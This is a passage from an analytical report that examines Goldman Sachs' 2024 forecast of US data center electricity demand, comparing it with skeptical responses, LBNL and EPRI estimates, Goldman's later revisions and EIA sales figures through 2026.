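### Does electricity limit AI?

Levi told the House that access to power had become the "pacing challenge" for data centers. His argument was mainly about time. A company can build a data center in 18 months to two years, he said, but permits for energy projects take five years on average, and those for transmission lines can take seven. A company could therefore have the money and computers for a data center but no electricity to run it.

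The April 2024 forecast doesn't show whether he was right, because it estimates data centers' demand for power and largely assumes that supply will meet it. Davenport's team asked utilities about shortages and found no "material concerns" about the supply of generating or transmission equipment over the next five years, but it warned about long queues to connect new plants to the grid and slow permits for transmission lines. Gas pipelines took about four years from announcement to operation, so any announced in 2024 would open in about 2028.

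But the team expected budgets to be the limit, and in its example of the server customer it explicitly assumed no limits from generation, transmission or grid connections.

Some readers have nevertheless taken the forecast as evidence that power limits AI. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that covers AI governance, lists Goldman's report as relevant to governing computing power because energy shortages "may act as a natural bottleneck on AI scaling". That may be true, but a forecast of 160% growth doesn't show it, because high demand becomes a bottleneck only if supply fails to keep up. Davenport's team thought existing plants could meet about half of the growth in US demand.

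The supply of equipment looked worse a year later. At the April 2025 hearing, Palmer said the country lacked the factories to make enough turbines for new power plants. Mills said in his opening statement that companies were already building gas turbines rapidly. But when Fedorchak asked him about efficiency, he agreed that supply chain problems would probably prevent the country from building enough capacity in time.

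Goldman's staff also became more worried. On a Goldman Sachs (2025) podcast recorded that July, the host recalled a colleague saying that power might be one of the biggest constraints on AI. By November, Goldman Sachs (2025) had gone further, writing in a paper that slow growth in power supply was already "stifling AI development by limiting data center activity". The paper also promotes the bank's experience in raising money for new technology, so Goldman has a commercial interest in presenting the problem as urgent.

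Goldman's commodities analysts Hongcen Wei, Daan Struyven and Samantha Dart provided more detailed evidence in May 2026. They worked from a list of individual data centers and used permits, construction announcements and satellite images to track each one's progress. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) gives their forecast that US data centers' power demand would rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 41 GW in 2026 and 66 GW in 2027. They expected total capacity to reach about 95 GW by the end of 2027 and assumed that data centers would use 70% of it.

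This growth is much faster than GS SUSTAIN had forecast. If the draw rises steadily from 41 GW to 66 GW during 2027, data centers will use about 470 TWh that year. The April 2024 report's base case was 398 TWh in 2030.

The analysts also expected long delays. In the past, about 72% of the data centers due to open within a year had opened on time. They predicted that only about 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year would open on time, and about half of the capacity scheduled for the next two years.

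The 66 GW forecast seems to include the delays already, so it probably doesn't need to be cut by almost half to account for them. The analysts' adjusted estimate for the last nine months of 2026 is 11.5 GW of new capacity. Adding the 2.2 GW that opened in the first three months gives 13.7 GW, almost exactly the 13.6 GW in their main forecast for the year.

The analysts named shortages of labor and supplies as the most common causes of the delays, so the delays do not show that power is the main obstacle either. They also noted that developers apply to build in several regions and go ahead only at the best site, so some projects disappear from the schedule without any shortage. Growth could even be faster than they forecast, because heavy spending might cut construction time to as little as a year.

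The analysts' evidence for a power limit is stronger for individual regions. Planned power plants fall well short of expected demand in the Mid-Atlantic, the Mid-Continent and the Northwest, and these regions may have to turn some data centers away. The analysts expected already tight supply to hold back construction in Tennessee, New England and Florida. In Texas and Georgia, which have many new plants on the way, they expected data centers to put little extra strain on the grid.

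Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told the House in 2025 that Texas added 25 GW of new generation between 2021 and 2023. He credited the state's more flexible rules for connecting plants to the grid. If he is right, how much electricity limits AI depends partly on how a region runs its grid, and companies can avoid some of the limit by building elsewhere.

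## Skeptical responses and the test of later data

Jonathan Koomey, the energy researcher quoted in The New Republic, argued the skeptical case at greater length in February 2025 in *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Das, Koomey and Schmidt, 2025), a report for the Bipartisan Policy Center in Washington. He and his coauthors cited Davenport's report as one of several by consultants and investment advisers that had amplified fears of a power crisis. They found no sign of "explosive" growth in national electricity use, which fell between 2022 and 2023 and had grown by only about 0.3% a year since 2014.

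Das and colleagues also compared past forecasts with actual generation for 14 utilities and grid operators, which cover about three quarters of US generation. The forecasts were usually too high. In 2023 these organizations expected growth of about 2.4% a year through 2033, the same rate that Davenport's team forecast for the country through 2030.

National totals are a weak test of data center growth, though. The annual figures in the report end in 2023, when data centers used less than 5% of US electricity, so a change in the weather could easily hide their growth. The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) has since finalized its numbers for those years. In EIA's *Electric Power Monthly* (2026), total sales fall by 53 TWh in 2023, but sales to households alone fall by 59 TWh. Das and colleagues had reported that sales to commercial customers, which include data centers, also fell,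 but the final figures show a 1.2% increase.

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, paid for the report. It would sell fewer chips if regulators delayed new data centers for fear of power shortages, so it had a reason to welcome reassurance about the grid. But Das and colleagues also questioned whether demand for AI would grow as fast as the industry expected, which Nvidia is unlikely to have asked them to do.

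To show that data centers were only one cause of rising demand, they combined the highest forecast from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) with a scenario in which Americans switch quickly to electric cars and heating. In this combined scenario, data centers accounted for a quarter of the growth between 2020 and 2030, and for about 8% of all US electricity in 2030. They did not call Goldman's base case of 8% impossible, but in February 2025 they treated about the same share as an extreme case.

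### The 1999 internet forecast

Koomey had disputed a similar forecast before. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills, the same Mills who later testified to Congress, wrote in *Forbes* that the digital economy could use half of US electricity within a decade. Koomey, then at LBNL, told Latitude Media that proponents of the claim believed computers already used 13% of the country's electricity, while he and his colleagues found that the share was 3%.

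Data centers' electricity use did double between 2000 and 2005. The industry responded by making its equipment and buildings more efficient. Koomey said that between 2010 and 2018 the amount of computing done in data centers rose about sixfold, while their electricity use rose by only 6%.

The precedent is a good reason to distrust long extrapolations, but it fits Goldman's forecast poorly in one respect. Koomey's team refuted the earlier claim by showing that its starting point was four times too high, whereas Goldman's for the US was, if anything, too low.

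Koomey's view of the recent past has also changed. *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* (Koomey, 2026) introduced a guide for regulators that he and colleagues had written with the group GridLab. In the guide, they warn regulators against "amazing factoids" and tell them to examine the assumptions behind any forecast of explosive growth. They also accept that data centers' share of US electricity rose from about 2% in 2020 to 4.4% in 2023. By then nobody seriously denied that the growth had begun, and the argument was about how long it would last.

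### Doubts about AI's profits

One objection is that AI companies may not earn enough to keep building. To support this, Das and colleagues cited another Goldman publication, *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?*, by Allison Nathan, Jenny Grimberg and Ashley Rhodes. It appeared on 25 June 2024, two months after Davenport's report. People who expected a surge in power demand and people who doubted it therefore both drew on Goldman's research.

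The two publications can both be right. A company can spend heavily on a technology that never repays the cost, and its servers use electricity in the meantime. Power demand would fall short of the forecast only when the company stopped buying servers or switched them off.

In February 2025, Goldman analyst James Schneider forecast that data centers worldwide would draw 84 GW in 2027, up from about 55 GW. Goldman estimated that the 2027 figure could differ by 9–13 GW, about a third to a half of the expected growth, if businesses adopted AI more slowly or earned less from it. The April 2024 forecast was less exposed to this risk because ordinary computing accounted for more than two-thirds of the growth it predicted.

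Inside Climate News' *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition* raised a similar doubt in July 2026. It cited a report that OpenAI was on course to miss its advertising revenue target by about 90%, and found little evidence that AI data centers have a sustainable business model. That same week, the research firm BloombergNEF had raised its forecast of US data center demand in 2035 to 194 GW, 83% above its forecast from six months earlier.

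Companies have kept buying AI chips so far. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), an LBNL update from June 2026, estimates shipments of just over seven million AI chips in 2024 and forecasts 19 million in 2030. The 2030 figure is a guess about what customers will want. The record up to 2026 doesn't rule out a collapse in AI spending in 2028, which would leave Goldman's forecast for 2030 too high.

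Inside Climate News also points to local opposition and the difficulty of building enough power plants. New York had just adopted the first statewide moratorium on data center development. BloombergNEF had counted 20 canceled projects that year, but many more were going ahead. Oil & Gas Watch's *AI demand expected to drive U.S. power use to record highs* (2026) reported that in August the governor of Texas announced a pause on new data centers and EIA slightly lowered its forecast of the state's electricity use. These obstacles could hold electricity use below the forecasts even if companies want every data center they have planned.

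### DeepSeek and efficiency

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model that reportedly cost much less to develop and run than its American rivals. Shares in power companies fell. Das and colleagues, whose report was about to come out, added a note that the model illustrated their point about efficiency. If developers could do the same work with far less computing, forecasts made by multiplying servers by watts would be too high.

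Goldman's analysts didn't lower their forecast. Schneider said there were still questions about how DeepSeek had trained its model and whether it could scale. He added that lower spending might help the industry by reducing the oversupply of data centers that he saw as a risk from 2027. Alberto Gandolfi, who covers European utilities, thought the effect on Europe was unclear, but stressed that 35–40% of a large cloud company's energy goes to cooling, whatever the technology. That is a weak defense because cooling removes the heat that servers produce, so servers that use less electricity also need less cooling.

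Technology companies soon announced more spending. Many people, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, explained this with the Jevons paradox, the idea that making something more efficient can increase its total energy use. Koomey objected that the usual effect is small. People who buy a more efficient car drive a little more, which typically cancels 10–20% of the saving. He thought the argument rested on a belief that demand for AI has no limit, and that people should debate that belief openly.

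Koomey's general point still holds, but the evidence since DeepSeek is against a quick repeat of the 2010s. Marshall (2026), in *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, quotes the LBNL update's conclusion that growth in computing more than offsets the gains from better hardware. The move to large cloud data centers, which accounted for part of the earlier improvement, was also nearly complete by 2020.

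A more technical objection is that Goldman's model may have relied on too high an estimate of electricity use in 2022. GS SUSTAIN had inferred a sharp slowdown in efficiency gains after 2020 from the International Energy Agency's estimate of about 350 TWh. In October 2024 the agency published a range of 240–340 TWh for the same year, and Das and colleagues could not work out how it had arrived at either number. If the bottom of the range is correct, electricity use hardly grew from a peer-reviewed estimate for 2020, and much of the slowdown never happened.

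The US figures make the bottom of that range hard to believe. Data centers' share of US electricity more than doubled between 2020 and 2023, which would be surprising if their electricity use worldwide had stayed almost flat for most of that time. Still, the agency's revision shows how uncertain a forecast's starting figure can be. The range for 2022 was 100 TWh wide, more than a quarter of the figure GS SUSTAIN had relied on.

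### Duplicate requests

Das and colleagues warned that adding up developers' requests to utilities will count some data centers more than once, and that no public national register exists to correct the total. In response, utilities have begun to set stricter rules for which projects they count and to give each one a probability.

This is a serious problem for utilities' forecasts and may affect some of the newer national ones. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) uses state data on operating data centers, construction and announced plans. It projects that data centers will use 9–17% of US electricity in 2030, a range 60% higher than EPRI's previous one. Some of that increase reflects actual construction, but the announced plans may include sites that developers will drop.

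Duplicate requests matter much less for the 8% and 160% figures, because GS SUSTAIN counted AI servers and computing workloads. LBNL also counts equipment, and a server is installed in only one building even if its owner has asked several utilities for power. Counting servers has its own weakness, which Koomey described to Latitude Media as treating "NVIDIA's business plan" as a growth forecast. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that shipment forecasts become especially uncertain beyond the period covered by customer orders, which is six months to two years.

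### Goldman's own revisions

Goldman has raised its worldwide forecast since April 2024. All four of these figures measure growth from 2023 to 2030:

| Published | Growth by 2030 | Equivalent yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 160% | 14.6% |
| February 2025 | up to 165% | 14.9% |
| Undated | 175% | 15.5% |
| March 2026 | 220% | 18.1% |

The 165% figure comes from an article about the work of Schneider's team, which models power in gigawatts, and is not a simple update of the 160% figure. The article's numbers are inconsistent. A 165% increase from a base of about 56 GW would bring demand to roughly 148 GW, but the article gives a forecast of only about 122 GW of data center capacity worldwide by the end of 2030. Goldman may have taken the percentage from one model and the gigawatts from another.

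The large change came in Goldman Sachs' *AI/Data Center Power Demand* (2026), which raised forecast growth between 2023 and 2030 from 175% to 220%. On the April 2024 base of about 406 TWh, that would mean roughly 1,300 TWh in 2030, up from 1,056 TWh in the original forecast. The 220% figure is close to the original bull case of 240%. Goldman has also used a figure of 170%, which counts growth from 2025 rather than 2023. The two figures agree if data centers' electricity use rose by about 19% between 2023 and 2025.

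Das and colleagues had compared the original forecast with the early 2000s, when data centers' power use grew about 16% a year, and wrote that growth at or above that rate was unlikely to last very long. The 160% forecast implied annual growth just under that rate, while the 220% forecast implies growth above it, in an industry that is already many times larger than in the early 2000s.

### Newer estimates of data center use

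No agency meters all US data centers, so even figures for past years come from models. LBNL's December 2024 report estimated that they used 176 TWh in 2023, while Goldman's forecast implies about 150 TWh, or 15% less. Smith and colleagues have since lowered LBNL's estimates for recent years slightly, mainly because companies received fewer AI chips than earlier data had indicated. They estimate that data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, while Goldman's base case implies about 172 TWh.

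The gap between Goldman's forecast and estimates of actual use may have closed in 2025. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) estimates that year's use at more than 200 TWh, or 4.8% of US demand, and Goldman's path reaches about 198 TWh. On these estimates, Goldman started too low and then assumed faster growth than occurred, so the two errors roughly canceled out. But estimates of current use still vary. BloombergNEF puts it at 5.9% of US electricity, according to Inside Climate News.

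Forecasts for 2030 have moved much further from Goldman's. Smith and colleagues' central estimate is 649 TWh, over 60% more than Goldman's 398 TWh and well above its bull case of 533 TWh. Their full range is 521–843 TWh, or 9.5–15.3% of US electricity, so even their lowest share is above Goldman's 8%.

Other forecasts overlap with EPRI's new range. Smith and colleagues note that this range starts at roughly 390 TWh and that the International Energy Agency forecast about 430 TWh in early 2025. The agency's method was broadly similar to LBNL's, and Smith and colleagues attribute the difference between the two forecasts to assumptions about how many servers and AI chips companies would buy.

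A newer forecast therefore cannot confirm an older one. LBNL and GS SUSTAIN both multiply the amount of equipment by the power it draws, and both assume that AI machines last about five years. If companies replaced AI chips after four years, LBNL's central estimate would fall by 9%. If the chips that answer users' queries were busier and drew more power when idle, it would rise by over 20%. LBNL's data are newer and its method is much easier to check than Goldman's, so its forecast deserves more weight. But if chip sales slump, both forecasts will be too high.

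### Measured electricity sales

EIA does measure how much electricity utilities sell. Its figures can't isolate data centers, but they limit how fast data centers can have grown.

| | Sales to all customers | Change | Sales to commercial customers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,927 TWh | | 1,391 TWh | |
| 2023 | 3,874 TWh | −1.3% | 1,408 TWh | +1.2% |
| 2024 | 3,975 TWh | +2.6% | 1,451 TWh | +3.0% |
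| 2025 | 4,058 TWh | +2.1% | 1,493 TWh | +2.9% |
| January–August 2026 | 2,810 TWh | about +2% | 1,041 TWh | about +4% |

The 2026 figures come from EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026), and the changes compare them with the same months of 2025.

Commercial electricity sales rose by about 43 TWh in both 2024 and 2025. Goldman's base case has data centers adding 22 TWh in 2024 and 26 TWh in 2025, well within those increases. LBNL's central forecast has them adding an average of 76 TWh a year from 2024 to 2030, nearly twice what the whole commercial sector added in 2025. Data center use could have grown by more than commercial sales did, since utilities may classify some data centers as industrial, sales figures leave out electricity that data centers generate for themselves, and other businesses may be using less. Even so, LBNL's forecast implies a sharp acceleration, and the sales figures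 show only a modest one so far.

EIA doesn't expect that acceleration in 2027 either. In its October 2026 outlook, it forecasts that commercial sales will grow 3.7% in 2026 and 2.8% in 2027, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). The 2.8% rise is again about 43 TWh.

Whether Davenport's forecast of 2.4% annual growth in total US demand looks accurate depends on the starting year. Sales grew by 2.3% a year between 2023 and 2025, almost exactly as forecast. But the forecast started in 2022, and growth from that year is only 1.1% a year because sales dipped in 2023. Weather also affects the later years. EIA's November *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) attributes part of the growth in 2026 to a hot summer.

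Total demand has grown more slowly since 2022 than the forecast implied. Sales would have to grow by about 3.2% a year from 2025 to reach the forecast increase of 21% by 2030. EIA expects total consumption to grow by 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027. If sales grow at those rates, they would then need to grow by about 4% a year until 2030.

The 8% is data centers' share of total demand, so slower growth in that total would raise it. EIA's *Use of electricity* puts total US consumption in 2025, including power businesses generate for themselves, at about 4,200 TWh. If that grows 2% a year and data centers reach the 398 TWh that Goldman forecast, they will use about 8.6% of US electricity in 2030.
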